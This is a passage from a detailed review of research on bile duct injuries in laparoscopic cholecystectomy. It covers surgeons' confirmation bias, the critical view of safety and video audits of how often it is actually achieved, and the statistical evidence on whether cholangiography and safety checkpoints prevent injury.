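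Lack of skill is another possible explanation. *Project interpret cholangiogram at the SAGES 2024 Education & Innovation Center* (Hannah, Bloom and Schwaitzberg, 2025) tested 88 surgeons and trainees at a conference with a multiple-choice quiz on cholangiograms. Fully trained surgeons answered 79% of the questions on bile duct injuries correctly, compared with 53% for trainees in their first three years. The trained surgeons got only 56% right on normal X-rays, perhaps because people taking a quiz expect to find something wrong. However, the quiz had only three questions on injuries and two on normal X-rays, and it lacked the pressure of an operation.

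Surgeons may also have become better at using cholangiograms, which are X-rays of the bile ducts. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of patients referred to a hospital in Queensland, Australia. Among those who had a cholangiogram, surgeons recognised the injury during the operation in 7 of 21 cases between 1990 and 2000, and in 32 of 43 between 2001 and 2022. The study did not separate routine cholangiograms from those taken on suspicion, so it is unclear whether surgeons were reading them better or suspecting injuries more often. Some of the 11 injuries that went unrecognised in the later period may have happened after the cholangiogram.

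How often surgeons recognise an injury, by any means, also varies widely between hospitals. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* reports that, among patients later treated at a centre in the sub-Himalayan region, surgeons recognised 15 of 23 injuries during the operation. *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico* cites a rate of 17% for a hospital in Mexico City. These rates are hard to compare because hospitals receive different kinds of patients, but a low rate is evidently not inevitable.

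### Confirmation bias, fixation and plan continuation

Researchers use three terms for a surgeon's failure to change course. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or give more weight to evidence that supports a belief, and to discount evidence against it. Fixation means holding to a first interpretation while evidence against it accumulates. Plan continuation means carrying on with a plan after the reasons for it have weakened.

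Fixation, discounting contrary evidence, and continuing a plan despite doubts often occur together, but they don't have to. A surgeon can remain fixated on the wrong identification without having discounted where the duct goes, because they never noticed it. If a surgeon begins to doubt the identification but cuts anyway because the operation is nearly finished, they are continuing the plan without being fixated.

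All three seem to have played a part in Hugh's first case. An experienced surgeon at a teaching hospital was removing a 49-year-old man's gallbladder. Adhesions and a faulty gas pump made it hard to see. The surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct and injected dye into it. The dye flowed only downwards, but the surgeon told the assistant that this was "nothing to worry about" and happened all the time, because the lower end of the duct offered little resistance. When bile leaked during the rest of the dissection, the surgeon attributed it to an insignificant accessory duct.

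The next day, the patient had pain and a swollen abdomen, which the doctors blamed on the bowel slowing down after surgery. On the second day, a scan showed fluid in the abdomen, and they took it for rinsing fluid left over from the operation. On the third day, the patient was slightly jaundiced and bile appeared in the drain. The surgeon told a junior doctor that a significant leak was unlikely because the cystic duct had been in clear view and now had two clips on it.

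On the fourth day, the surgeon reopened the abdomen, removed a large amount of bile and found its source. The source was the upper end of the severed bile duct, but the surgeon mistook it for a small leak where the gallbladder had been attached to the liver, and stitched it closed. Another surgeon later found that a length of the common bile duct was missing and that the right hepatic artery had been cut. The patient died 17 days after the first operation.

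The surgeon's remark about the clips is an example of confirmation bias. The bile in the drain was evidence that the surgeon had clipped the wrong duct, but the surgeon dismissed it because of the original identification. Going ahead with the removal after the abnormal X-ray was plan continuation. The belief persisted even through the reoperation, which is fixation. But fear of having injured the patient could also have made the harmless explanations attractive.

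The mistake may have been harder to correct because the contradicting signs came one at a time. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a 2017 pilot study, notes that confirmation bias is more likely when information arrives in sequence. In Hugh's case, the signs arrived over four days, and each time the surgeon had to explain only the latest one.

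### How many signs does it take?

*Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Stewart and Way, 2004) examined 280 injuries to find out what helped surgeons recognise them. Stewart and Way had both worked on the earlier study, and the new series probably includes many of the same patients, so it isn't independent confirmation. Surgeons again recognised a quarter of the injuries during the operation, and those who noted more abnormalities were more likely to recognise the injury.

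| Abnormalities noted | Injuries recognised during the operation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 82% |

Stewart and Way concluded that it took three abnormalities to overcome confirmation bias. But surgeons write their notes after the operation, and those who have discovered an injury have more reason to list everything that looked odd than those who think the operation went well. Recognising the injury could therefore have increased the number of abnormalities in the notes. We learn almost nothing from the first row, since a surgeon who recognises an injury has by definition found something abnormal.

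The kind of abnormality also mattered. Surgeons who noted an additional duct recognised the injury in 76% of cases, compared with 5% for those who did not. But those who noted unusual blood vessels recognised it in only 13% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. Perhaps unusual vessels seemed to explain a confusing view, so surgeons stopped looking for another explanation. Taking a routine cholangiogram made little difference to the recognition rate (22% with one and 19% without).

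Odd findings do seem to be a real warning. *Operative Reports* (Stewart, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) compared notes from 125 operations with a bile duct injury and 125 uncomplicated ones, and found that irregular signs were associated with injury. Unlike the other two studies, it included normal operations. But half of the operations it compared involved an injury. In ordinary practice only a few in a thousand do, and most surgeons who see one odd sign will not have injured the duct.

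### When nothing prompts a second opinion

A surgeon who reconsidered the whole operation at every odd sign would struggle to finish it. Dekker and Hugh describe a trade-off between keeping a stable interpretation when the signs are ambiguous and changing course with each new sign. The surgeon risks either fixating on one interpretation or switching back and forth between several, and can't know at the time which mistake they are closer to making.

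One suggested remedy is to bring in someone who did not take part in the original interpretation. But a surgeon who feels sure of having found the right duct has "no trigger for seeking a second opinion". In Hugh's first case, the surgeon had several opportunities to ask for one but was confident enough to reassure the people who might have given it.

Others may notice the problem but be unable to change the surgeon's mind. In Hugh's second case, a patient was in severe pain and draining bile after her operation. She wanted an X-ray of her bile ducts before a second operation, but the surgeon persuaded her to go ahead without one. The surgeon then tied off the severed main duct, mistaking it for the stump of the cystic duct.

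The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA) describes a case in which a team member might have asked whether leaking bile was coming from somewhere other than the gallbladder, which a pathologist later found intact. It argues that staff need to feel safe asking such questions. The surgeon also has to respond by checking, since a confident answer can end the discussion without any new evidence.

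Dekker and Hugh also recommend training surgeons to look for signs that would refute their identification. Way and colleagues cite evidence that people can become less prone to confirmation bias in particular settings if they learn which findings contradict their belief and why. For example, surgeons could learn to trace the supposed cystic duct downwards before cutting it and to stop if it runs behind the duodenum. They could do this in every operation, however sure they felt.

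## How does the critical view of safety test an identification, and how often is it really met?

The critical view of safety requires the surgeon, in every gallbladder removal, to see that three conditions hold at once before clipping or cutting anything.

| Condition | Mistake it excludes |
|---|---|
| The hepatocystic triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue. | Overlooking a duct or artery that the tissue hides |
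| The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver. | Taking a duct stuck to the gallbladder for part of its wall |
| Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder. | Taking the common bile duct for the cystic duct, since the common hepatic duct would then appear as an extra connection |

The conditions depend on one another. While fat still covers the triangle, a third structure could lie hidden beneath it, so counting two isn't enough. Clearing the triangle may not be enough either if the common hepatic duct has stuck to the gallbladder, so the surgeon also has to lift the lower part of the gallbladder off the liver. If all three conditions hold, the two remaining structures should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery, whatever the surgeon believed beforehand. The surgeon doesn't need to expose the common bile duct.

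### A method from open surgery

Strasberg, Hertl and Soper named the critical view of safety in *An analysis of the problem of biliary injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1995), but gave only a brief description and a picture. Strasberg and Brunt explained the reasoning behind it in *Rationale and Use of the Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2010).

In open surgery, surgeons already identified the cystic duct and artery in two steps. First they put a loop of thread around what looked like each one, without cutting it. Then they separated the whole gallbladder from the liver, until it hung from those two structures alone.

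Surgeons who tried to copy this through small cuts found it hard to free the gallbladder completely while the duct and artery were intact, and once free, it tended to twist on them. The critical view is a compromise in which the surgeon frees only the lower part of the gallbladder, far enough to expose the cystic plate, the layer of fibrous tissue between the gallbladder and the liver. When inflammation is mild, freeing a centimetre or so may be enough. But scarred tissue in the triangle can have the same dull white colour as the plate, and then the surgeon has to free more.

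Some surgeons stop too early, after opening one gap between the duct and the artery and another between the artery and the liver, and count these two "windows" as the critical view. Strasberg and Brunt reject this because the surgeon hasn't yet clearly reached the plate. It should be obvious that the only step left after cutting the duct and artery is to take the rest of the gallbladder off the liver. They also want the surgeon to look at the duct and artery from the front and the back.

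Strasberg and Brunt stress that the critical view is a way of identifying structures, not of dissecting them. They compare it to hunting rules that require a hunter to see an animal's head and torso, not just its legs, before firing. Dissection takes time, but the surgeon can confirm an identification only at a single moment, with the instruments still. They therefore recommend that the surgeon pause to show the view and that, ideally, the assistant agree it is complete.

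### Why a funnel shape proves little

The older way to identify the cystic duct is the infundibular method. It is named after the infundibulum, the funnel-shaped lower end of the gallbladder. The surgeon frees a duct and follows it upwards until it widens. The widening is supposed to show that the duct leads into the gallbladder and is therefore the cystic duct.

*The "Hidden Cystic Duct" Syndrome and the Infundibular Technique of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Strasberg, Eagon and Drebin, 2000) explains how the common bile duct can produce the same funnel shape. When inflammation hides the cystic duct, the surgeon may instead follow the common bile duct upwards to where it divides into the cystic duct and the common hepatic duct. Inflamed tissue covers the gap between these diverging branches, so their outer edges look like the sides of a funnel. An inflamed gallbladder lying over the ducts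 can create a similar false funnel.

One study examined the surgeons' notes from 21 operations in which misidentifying the cystic duct had led to injury. None of the 21 surgeons had cleared the triangle completely, and in 17 cases the surgeon's first step there was to cut the supposed cystic duct. Only ten of those 17 surgeons gave a reason for the identification, and eight of the ten wrote that the duct seemed to join the gallbladder. One surgeon had followed the duct for 1.5 cm onto what looked like the gallbladder and taken this as proof.

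These numbers don't show that the infundibular method is more dangerous. Strasberg and colleagues had no count of uninjured patients whose surgeons had used it. Textbooks usually described this method, so it would turn up in many injuries even if it were no worse than the alternatives. Singh and Brunt cite a later survey of 374 surgeons in which 56% still used the infundibular method and 27% used the critical view.

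The anatomy is a better reason for preferring the critical view. A surgeon can see a funnel after freeing the cystic duct, but also after freeing the common bile duct in a patient with inflammation, so the funnel does little to distinguish the two. Strasberg and colleagues say the infundibular method misled skilled and experienced surgeons too, which counts against blaming the errors on poor technique.

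Suppose a surgeon using the critical view makes the same initial mistake and frees the common bile duct. The surgeon hasn't yet identified the artery, cleared the triangle or exposed the plate, so the duct stays uncut. Meeting these remaining conditions is difficult because the real cystic duct and the common hepatic duct are in the way. Strasberg and Brunt regard this difficulty as a useful warning that something is wrong. A surgeon who ignores the warning and keeps dissecting can still injure a duct through the dissection itself.

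### What surgeons write and what the video shows

Surgeons may not follow the rule, and they may say its conditions were met when they were not. El Sayed, Abd El Naser and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Structured Education on Young Surgeons’ Ability*, describe a "CVS Paradox" in which some centres report using the critical view but their injury rates have stayed the same. One possible explanation is that surgeons at these centres often report a view they haven't achieved.

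Dutch guidelines make the critical view the standard method and ask surgeons to record whether they achieved it. *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Nijssen, Schreinemakers and colleagues, 2015) compared these records with videos at a large teaching hospital in Breda. Surgeons recorded the critical view in 52 of 65 operations (80%), but reviewers saw it in only seven (10.8%).

The 10.8% comes from 65 operations that were all followed by complications, though people often cite it as if it described gallbladder surgery in general. Of the 1,108 patients the hospital had treated, 98 had a complication, and usable videos existed for 65 of these. Many of the complications, such as wound infections or unexplained abdominal pain, had no obvious connection to the bile ducts. In a comparison group of 75 planned operations without complications, the notes recorded the view in 97% and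 the reviewers saw it in 72%.

If the two groups were typical of the hospital's patients with and without complications, the overall rate would be about 67%. The same team's follow-up study supports this estimate. Nijssen, Schreinemakers and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy by Teaching Interventions*, found the view on 69% of videos before a teaching programme began.

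It is less clear why the rate was so low in operations with complications. Failing to achieve the view should not cause a wound infection. Difficult operations may lead to both an incomplete view and many kinds of complications, so the gap between 10.8% and 72% does not measure how much the critical view protects patients.

The most worrying false confirmations were in the 11 videotaped operations with a bile duct injury. Surgeons recorded the critical view in their notes for 73% of these operations, but the reviewers didn't see it in any of the videos. Nijssen and colleagues could not tell whether the surgeons believed what they wrote or had used a routine phrase.

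The teaching programme in the follow-up study was a lecture, a handout and a video, all repeated after nine months. The share of operations with the view rose from 69% to 73% after the first round and 82% after the second. With 229 videos in all, this rise could have been due to chance. Nijssen and colleagues suggest showing surgeons their own results instead. Singh and Brunt describe a small study of a similar approach, in which five surgeons with low scores received individual coaching. Surgeons with incomplete views had averaged 1.75 points out of 6, and the five who were coached reached an average of 3.75, still well short of a complete view.

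### Recent audits

More recent video reviews report widely different rates of surgeons achieving the view. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analysed videos that surgeons in Sichuan, China, had entered in a competition. In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* (Grüter, Daams and colleagues, 2024), a surgeon and a trainee scored each of 283 Dutch videos. In *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026), three experts reviewed operations at a hospital in Tel Aviv. *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 surgical teams in private hospitals in Veracruz, Mexico.

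| Operations | View reported in notes | View seen by reviewers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breda, 65 with complications | 80% | 11% | Nijssen and colleagues |
| Breda, 75 without complications | 97% | 72% | Nijssen and colleagues |
| Follow-up study, 229 before and after teaching | 92% | 76% | Singh and Brunt |
| Sichuan, 160 competition entries | Not compared | 15% | Jin and colleagues |
| Netherlands, 283 | Not compared | 53% (surgeons), 45% (trainees) | Grüter and colleagues |
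| Tel Aviv, 279 | 93% | 74% | Dayan and colleagues |
| Veracruz, 106 | Not compared | 55% | Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues |

The Sichuan rate is surprisingly low, since the surgeons had presumably chosen videos they were proud of. Many seem not to have known what the critical view requires. Of the 105 who answered a questionnaire, 81% recognised the basic concept, but only five (4.8%) picked out all three conditions without a mistake. Surgeons who misunderstood the condition about freeing the gallbladder from the liver had about nine times the odds of a low score, although the margin of error ran from 1.6 to 49.

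In Veracruz, the two structures entering the gallbladder were clearly visible in 81% of operations, but the cleared triangle was clearly visible in only 56% and the cystic plate in 54%. Surgeons often had the two structures in view without having done the dissection that would rule out a third. The scores also fell as gallbladder disease became more severe. This weakens the critical view as a checkpoint, because inflammation makes both misidentification and an incomplete view more likely. The check still protects the patient if the surgeon does not cut when the view is incomplete.

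The Tel Aviv figures show that a surgeon's report of the view can add little information about whether it was achieved. Experts judged that the view was missing in 72 operations, but the surgeons had recorded it as achieved in 59 of these, as not achieved in only seven, and had not mentioned it in the other six. The experts found the view in 74% of all 279 operations and in 77% of those where the surgeon reported it. Dayan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the discrepancy, including standard templates that assume success, the surgeon's own impression of the operation and worry about lawsuits.

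Reviewers also rely on judgement, and they sometimes disagree. In 29% of the videos that Grüter and colleagues studied, the surgeon and the trainee disagreed about whether the view was satisfactory. The three experts in Tel Aviv were unanimous in only 75% of cases. Some of the difference between hospitals may therefore come from how strict the reviewers were. Strictness is less able to explain the gap between notes and videos, because that gap appeared in each of these comparisons and always in the same direction.

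Some studies still treat what surgeons wrote as verified. In *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*, Addasi and Al-Sabe’ (2025) report rates of 70% for consultants and 60% for trainees at a hospital in Jordan. They relied on the surgeons' notes and acknowledge that this may have biased the result. Given the comparisons in Breda and Tel Aviv, the true rates could easily be lower.

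### The five-second pause

If surgeons know the conditions but don't always check them, a reminder at the right moment might help. Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues tested this at a university hospital in Strasbourg (*Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*, 2021). In December 2018, two of the researchers gave a short talk at a morning staff meeting, asking surgeons to stop for five seconds before clipping or cutting the cystic duct or artery, point out the three conditions and say them aloud to the assistant. The surgeons received no other training on the critical view during the study.

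The team compared videos of 171 operations from the year before the talk with 172 from the year after. Two reviewers judged each video, and a third settled their disagreements. For the main comparison, the team excluded operations in which the surgeon switched to a bailout, a safer substitute for the planned operation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions met | 15.9% (25 of 157) | 44.1% (64 of 145) |
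| Triangle cleared | 32.5% | 59.3% |
| Lower gallbladder freed | 26.8% | 64.1% |
| Only two structures entering | 54.1% | 71.7% |
| Bailouts, among all operations | 8.2% (14 of 171) | 15.7% (27 of 172) |
| Median time to the first clip | 17 min 26 s | 23 min 12 s |

Even if every bailout counts as a failure to achieve the view, the rate still rises from 15% to 37%. Trainees improved most, from 7% to 39%, but consultants also improved, from 29% to 51%.

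A five-second pause can't account for nearly six extra minutes before the first clip. Surgeons seem to have dissected more thoroughly before the pause, perhaps because they knew they would have to point to each condition. If so, the pause worked mainly by changing what surgeons did beforehand, and less by catching mistakes at the last moment.

Bailouts nearly doubled, which could mean that surgeons became more willing to change their plan when they couldn't get the view. But more of the second-year patients had a history of gallbladder inflammation (52%, up from 39%), which could also have led to more bailouts. Almost all the extra bailouts were fundus-first operations, in which the surgeon frees the gallbladder from the top downwards. These rose from 7 to 22, while partial removals rose from 2 to 3. How much safety this added is debatable, because *Error traps and vasculo-biliary injury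 in laparoscopic and open cholecystectomy* lists the fundus-first technique among the methods that usually work but can mislead surgeons under certain conditions.

Surgeons also mentioned the critical view by name in more of their notes after the talk, 28.8% compared with 1.3% before. Both figures are lower than the rates on video, whereas in Breda and Tel Aviv the rates in the notes were higher. But even before the talk, 97% of notes described identifying the cystic duct and artery, which a surgeon can do without ruling out a third structure. In the same period, the reviewers saw two and only two structures in just 54% of operations.

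Soon after the talk, surgeons achieved the view in almost 70% of operations, but within a year the rate had settled at about 45%. The early peak suggests that lack of skill was not the main obstacle.

The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pause. It compared one year with the next, so anything else that changed at the hospital could have contributed. The talk may have made surgeons more aware that colleagues might watch their videos, although the hospital was already recording operations routinely. One of the two reviewers had helped to introduce the rule, which may have influenced borderline judgements. There were no major bile duct injuries in either year, but at a rate of 0.3%, only about one would be expected in 343 operations.

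In 81 of the 145 completed operations after the talk, the surgeon went ahead without the full view. No observer was in the operating room to record whether surgeons paused, so some may have skipped the pause, while others may have paused and approved a view that the reviewers later rejected. A reminder would help surgeons who forget to pause, but those who approve an incomplete view need someone else to judge it. Skipped pauses are plausible, since consultants at the hospital in Jordan paused in only 80 of their 135 operations, although trainees there paused in all 15 of theirs.

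## Did verification checkpoints reduce bile duct injuries?

Surgeons who X-ray the bile ducts during the operation recognise more of the injuries they cause. Researchers disagree about whether they also cause fewer, and there is almost no direct evidence on whether the critical view of safety prevents injuries. The five-second pause in Strasbourg led surgeons to achieve the critical view much more often, but the study was too small to show whether this made patients safer.

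### Catching an injury sooner

Brunt, Deziel and colleagues pooled eight studies covering 1,256 bile duct injuries for the *Safe cholecystectomy multi society practice guideline* (2020). Surgeons who took a cholangiogram had about 2.9 times the odds of recognising the injury during the operation (margin of error 1.55 to 5.68). Singh and Brunt cite a review of 40 reports in which surgeons recognised 87% of injuries when they took cholangiograms routinely and 44.5% when they took them selectively.

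Some of this advantage is circular, because surgeons take some cholangiograms when they already suspect an injury. They also misread many routine ones. Even so, surgeons detected 90% of injuries in a series of more than 10,000 operations with routine cholangiography, cited by Mantke, Hafkesbrink and colleagues in *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* (2026). In the paper's own sample of 106 injuries, all from complaints to a German medical arbitration board, surgeons had detected only 30%.

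Recognising an injury does not ensure a good repair. In the German sample, the first repair was inadequate in 56% of the patients whose surgeons had noticed the injury during the operation. Four patients died of their injuries, including two whose surgeons had recognised the injury at the time.

A cholangiogram can also limit how bad an injury gets. If the surgeon mistakenly makes the small cut for the dye tube in the common bile duct, the duct is already injured, but the surgeon has not yet cut through it or removed a section. A surgeon who reads the X-ray correctly can stop there and repair a small hole. Researchers would record this as an injury prevented if they count only reconstructions, but as an injury detected if they count every injury.

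In Queensland, the proportion of referred patients who had received a cholangiogram rose from 36% in 1990–2000 to 66% in 2001–2022, and surgeons recognised more of the injuries during the operation. But Bidarmaghz and colleagues concluded that the injuries were no less severe. They didn't know how many gallbladder operations were done in the region, so they could not say whether injuries had become rarer.

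### What a run of operations without injuries can show

Much of the case for the critical view comes from hospitals that adopted it and then reported few injuries. Singh and Brunt list one series of 1,000 patients with no bile duct injuries and another of 3,042 with one major injury.

A hospital's run of operations without an injury, like a single surgeon's, is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If each operation carries a risk p, the chance of completing n operations without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n operations without an injury, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

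For 1,000 operations, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which is an ordinary rate of major injury. If the true risk were 0.2%, about one hospital in seven would, by chance, have no injuries in 1,000 operations.

The larger series is more informative. If the risk were 0.3%, its 3,042 operations would produce about nine injuries on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 900. The true rate in that series was probably below 0.16%. But the series had no comparison group, so the low rate could also reflect skilled surgeons or easier patients. Hospitals with good results also have more reason to publish them.

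Not every hospital that reports using the critical view has such results. *Iatrogenic Injury of Biliary Tree*, a study from a Polish hospital, reports that surgeons used the critical view in all laparoscopic gallbladder removals. They still injured a bile duct in 22 of 5,341 operations (0.4%), a total that includes open and converted surgery. Thirteen of the 22 injuries occurred in laparoscopic operations. Some of the laparoscopic operations may have lacked the critical view, since surgeons elsewhere often reported achieving it when reviewers could not find it on video.

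Brunt and colleagues pooled four series that used the critical view, with 5,446 operations in all, and calculated an injury rate of 2 in a million, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for the older infundibular method. The first figure can't be taken literally, because even with no injuries, 5,446 operations could only show that the risk was below about 1 in 1,800. The guideline panel itself considered the comparison at high risk of bias because the two groups of patients may have been very different.

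Another argument starts from a review, cited by Brunt and colleagues, of 528 injured patients treated in Amsterdam. Only 33 of the operation notes (6.3%) documented the critical view, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often surgeons documented it in operations that went well. Nearly all misidentification injuries would lack a true view in any case, because the common hepatic duct blocks it. This suggests that a complete view is good evidence of a correct identification, but a rule requiring it may still fail if surgeons cut without it.

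### The Italian comparison

In *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2020), Sgaramella, Gurrado and colleagues compared operations with and without the view. Surgeons in 30 Italian departments judged at the end of each operation whether they had achieved it. If they said yes, they had to send a video or two photographs to an outside expert, who checked the claim. The team excluded nine patients because the expert disagreed with the surgeon.

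Of the 604 patients analysed, 445 had the critical view and 159 did not. Five patients with the view (1.1%) and six without it (3.8%) had a bile duct injury, bleeding or both. After adjustment for other illnesses and waist size, the odds of a complication were 72% lower with the view (odds ratio 0.28, confidence interval 0.08 to 0.98). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very large or close to nothing. With one fewer complication among the patients without the view, the result would not have been statistically significant.

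Only five of the 11 patients had a bile duct injury. Surgeons had obtained the view in one of these five, who had a leak that doctors treated without another operation. They had not obtained it in the other four, two of whom had a main duct cut through.

The team also excluded 35 operations that the surgeon converted to open surgery, five of them because of a bile duct injury. The analysis therefore left out as many injuries as it included. If all five surgeons had lacked the view, the injury rates would have been 0.2% with it and 5.5% without. If all five had achieved it, the rates would have been 1.3% and 2.5%. The first possibility is more plausible, but the paper does not report whether these surgeons had achieved the view.

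Difficult anatomy could also explain the whole association, because it makes the view harder to achieve and injury more likely. With so few complications, there was little chance of separating these effects. None of the 109 patients with acute cholecystitis, a sudden inflammation of the gallbladder, had a complication, although this condition is an established risk factor for injury.

In their 2025 meta-analysis, Burns and colleagues found four studies of the critical view but could not link it to fewer injuries. Two of the studies compared it with other methods of dissection but had too few injuries to detect a difference. In a third, only 12.4% of operation notes described the view correctly, so it is doubtful that the researchers could tell who had used it.

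### How large a trial would have to be

A randomised trial would deal with the problem of difficult anatomy, because chance would spread the difficult patients evenly between the groups. The obstacle is size. Suppose a check halves the injury rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

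n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.004 and p₂ is 0.002. The term in square brackets is 0.00598 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is about 11,700. The whole trial would need more than 23,000 patients, of whom about 70 would be injured.

Brunt and colleagues give a smaller minimum, 4,500 patients per group, but still call such a trial impractical. By the same formula, groups of that size would be about enough to detect a fall in the injury rate from 0.4% to 0.1%, which is a large reduction to expect from any single check.

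Poor compliance would require an even larger trial. If only half the surgeons told to do the check did it, the rate in their group might fall only to 0.3%. Detecting that drop would take about 55,000 patients per group. Researchers who did not watch the operations might conclude that the check did not work, when surgeons had often skipped it.

The trials of cholangiography so far are tiny by comparison. Brunt and colleagues describe a review of eight trials with 1,715 patients, in which surgeons caused two major injuries and tore the cystic duct in two other patients while taking the X-ray. A further trial of 371 patients had one injury in each group. *Routine on-table cholangiography during cholecystectomy* (Sajid, Leaver and colleagues, 2012) combined four trials with 860 patients and found no significant difference in duct injuries. Operations with routine cholangiography took longer and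 had more complications overall, but surgeons found more stones in the bile duct.

### Who gets an X-ray

Because no trial has been large enough, researchers have turned to hospital and insurance records. *Intraoperative cholangiography and risk of common bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Flum, Dellinger and colleagues, 2003) analysed almost 1.6 million gallbladder removals in US Medicare patients between 1992 and 1999. Singh and Brunt report that 0.39% of patients who had a cholangiogram had a bile duct injury, compared with 0.58% of those who did not have one.

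The difference might come from the X-ray (cholangiogram) or from differences between the patients. When the gallbladder is badly inflamed, the surgeon may be unable to get a tube into the cystic duct. That patient counts as having had no X-ray and is also more likely to be injured, which makes the X-ray look protective. Inflammation is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. When a surgeon takes an X-ray because bile is already leaking, the bias is the opposite, and the X-ray looks harmful even though the injury came first.

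Singh and Brunt compare the national study with an analysis of 92,932 Texas Medicare patients, in which both patterns appear. The table groups the hospitals by how often their surgeons took cholangiograms.

| Share of operations with a cholangiogram | Injured, with cholangiogram | Injured, without | Injured, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11.6% | 0.96% | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| 11.6 to 28.8% | 0.34% | 0.27% | 0.29% |
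| 28.8 to 67.8% | 0.27% | 0.46% | 0.38% |
| 67.8% or more | 0.12% | 0.76% | 0.25% |

In hospitals that rarely used cholangiography, an X-ray of the bile ducts, patients who had it were almost four times as likely to be injured as those who didn't. In hospitals that used it most, patients who had it were about one-sixth as likely to be injured. The X-ray itself is unlikely to have caused such opposite results. Surgeons who seldom took one probably did so when something had gone wrong, and those who usually took one probably skipped it when the anatomy was too difficult.

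After researchers adjusted for recorded differences, such as age and other illnesses, the Texas patients without a cholangiogram still had 79% higher odds of injury. But insurance claims do not record how inflamed the tissue looked or why the surgeon took the X-ray.

The Texas team therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes a patient's chance of getting the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. They chose how often each hospital used the X-rays. If patients do not pick a hospital according to how difficult their gallbladder is to remove, patients at high-use and low-use hospitals should be similar, and any difference in injuries should come from the X-rays.

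Hospitals with below-average use of cholangiograms performed them on 12% of patients, and 0.29% of patients were injured. The other hospitals performed them on 63% of patients, and injuries were no less common, at 0.31%. In the full analysis, patients without a cholangiogram had 26% higher odds of injury, but the margin of error ran from 19% lower to 96% higher, so the result was not statistically significant.

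The Texas data do not rule out a substantial benefit from cholangiography, so they do not support the team's firm conclusion that it does not prevent injuries. The method loses precision because it in effect compares 307 hospitals instead of 92,932 patients. It also assumes that high-use and low-use hospitals are otherwise alike, but they differed somewhat in size and in links to medical schools. The method can still detect a clear effect. It showed that cholangiography led to more procedures to remove bile duct stones, as expected if surgeons were finding more stones.

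### England, Sweden and the Netherlands

The English records contain a similar contradiction. El-Dhuwaib and colleagues found that patients who had a cholangiogram had 2.7 times the odds of later needing a bile duct reconstruction, probably because surgeons used it when they suspected an injury. The team then grouped consultants by how often they had taken cholangiograms in the previous year, which depends less on what happened in any one operation. Patients of the frequent users had 31% lower odds of a reconstruction. The English and Texas results don't clearly disagree, because their margins of error overlap almost completely. The English team had six times as many patients, so it could detect a moderate difference more easily. Frequent users may also be more careful surgeons in other ways.

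*Iatrogenic bile duct injury: a population-based study* (Waage and Nilsson, 2006) analysed 152,776 Swedish operations between 1987 and 2001 and found 34% lower odds of injury with cholangiography. Brunt and colleagues describe a later study of 51,041 operations from the Swedish gallstone registry, which grouped patients whose surgeon intended to use cholangiography with those whose surgeon used it. This kept failed attempts out of the comparison group. Patients with acute cholecystitis had 56% lower odds of injury if the surgeon used or intended to use cholangiography, but patients who had never had acute cholecystitis had no benefit.

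That pattern makes sense if inflammation hides the anatomy and the X-ray shows what the surgeon cannot see. But it would also arise if surgeons planned fewer X-rays for the most severely inflamed patients, so confounding remains possible.

The most dramatic result comes from a Dutch university hospital. *Lower rate of major bile duct injury and increased intraoperative management* (Buddingh, Weersma and colleagues, 2011) compares the three years before and after the hospital made cholangiography routine. Major injuries fell from 1.9% (8 of 421 patients) to none in 435. Surgeons aimed for the critical view throughout, so its introduction can't explain the change.

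However, the old rate of 1.9% is several times the usual rate of major injury, and a hospital that changes its policy after a bad run will probably improve even if the policy does nothing. By the rule of three, no injuries in 435 operations is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%. Surgeons also attempted cholangiography in only 60% of patients under the "routine" policy. At the old rate, we would expect about three major injuries among the 175 or so patients without an attempt, but there were none. Injuries therefore seem to have fallen even among patients who never had the check, perhaps because surgeons became more careful generally, or by luck.

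The next table puts the main estimates in the same direction. A figure below 1 means fewer injuries with cholangiography.

| Comparison | Odds ratio (margin of error) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, ordinary adjustment | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | Texas Medicare records |
| Texas, instrumental variable | 0.79 (0.51–1.23) | Texas Medicare records |
| England, frequent users v others | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | El-Dhuwaib and colleagues |
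| Sweden, 1987–2001 | 0.66 (0.54–0.79) | Brunt and colleagues |
| Sweden, 2005–2010, acute cholecystitis | 0.44 (0.30–0.63) | Brunt and colleagues |
| Sweden, 2005–2010, never acute cholecystitis | 1.06 (0.75–1.49) | Brunt and colleagues |
| 14 pooled studies, adjusted | 0.81 (0.62–1.07) | Brunt and colleagues |
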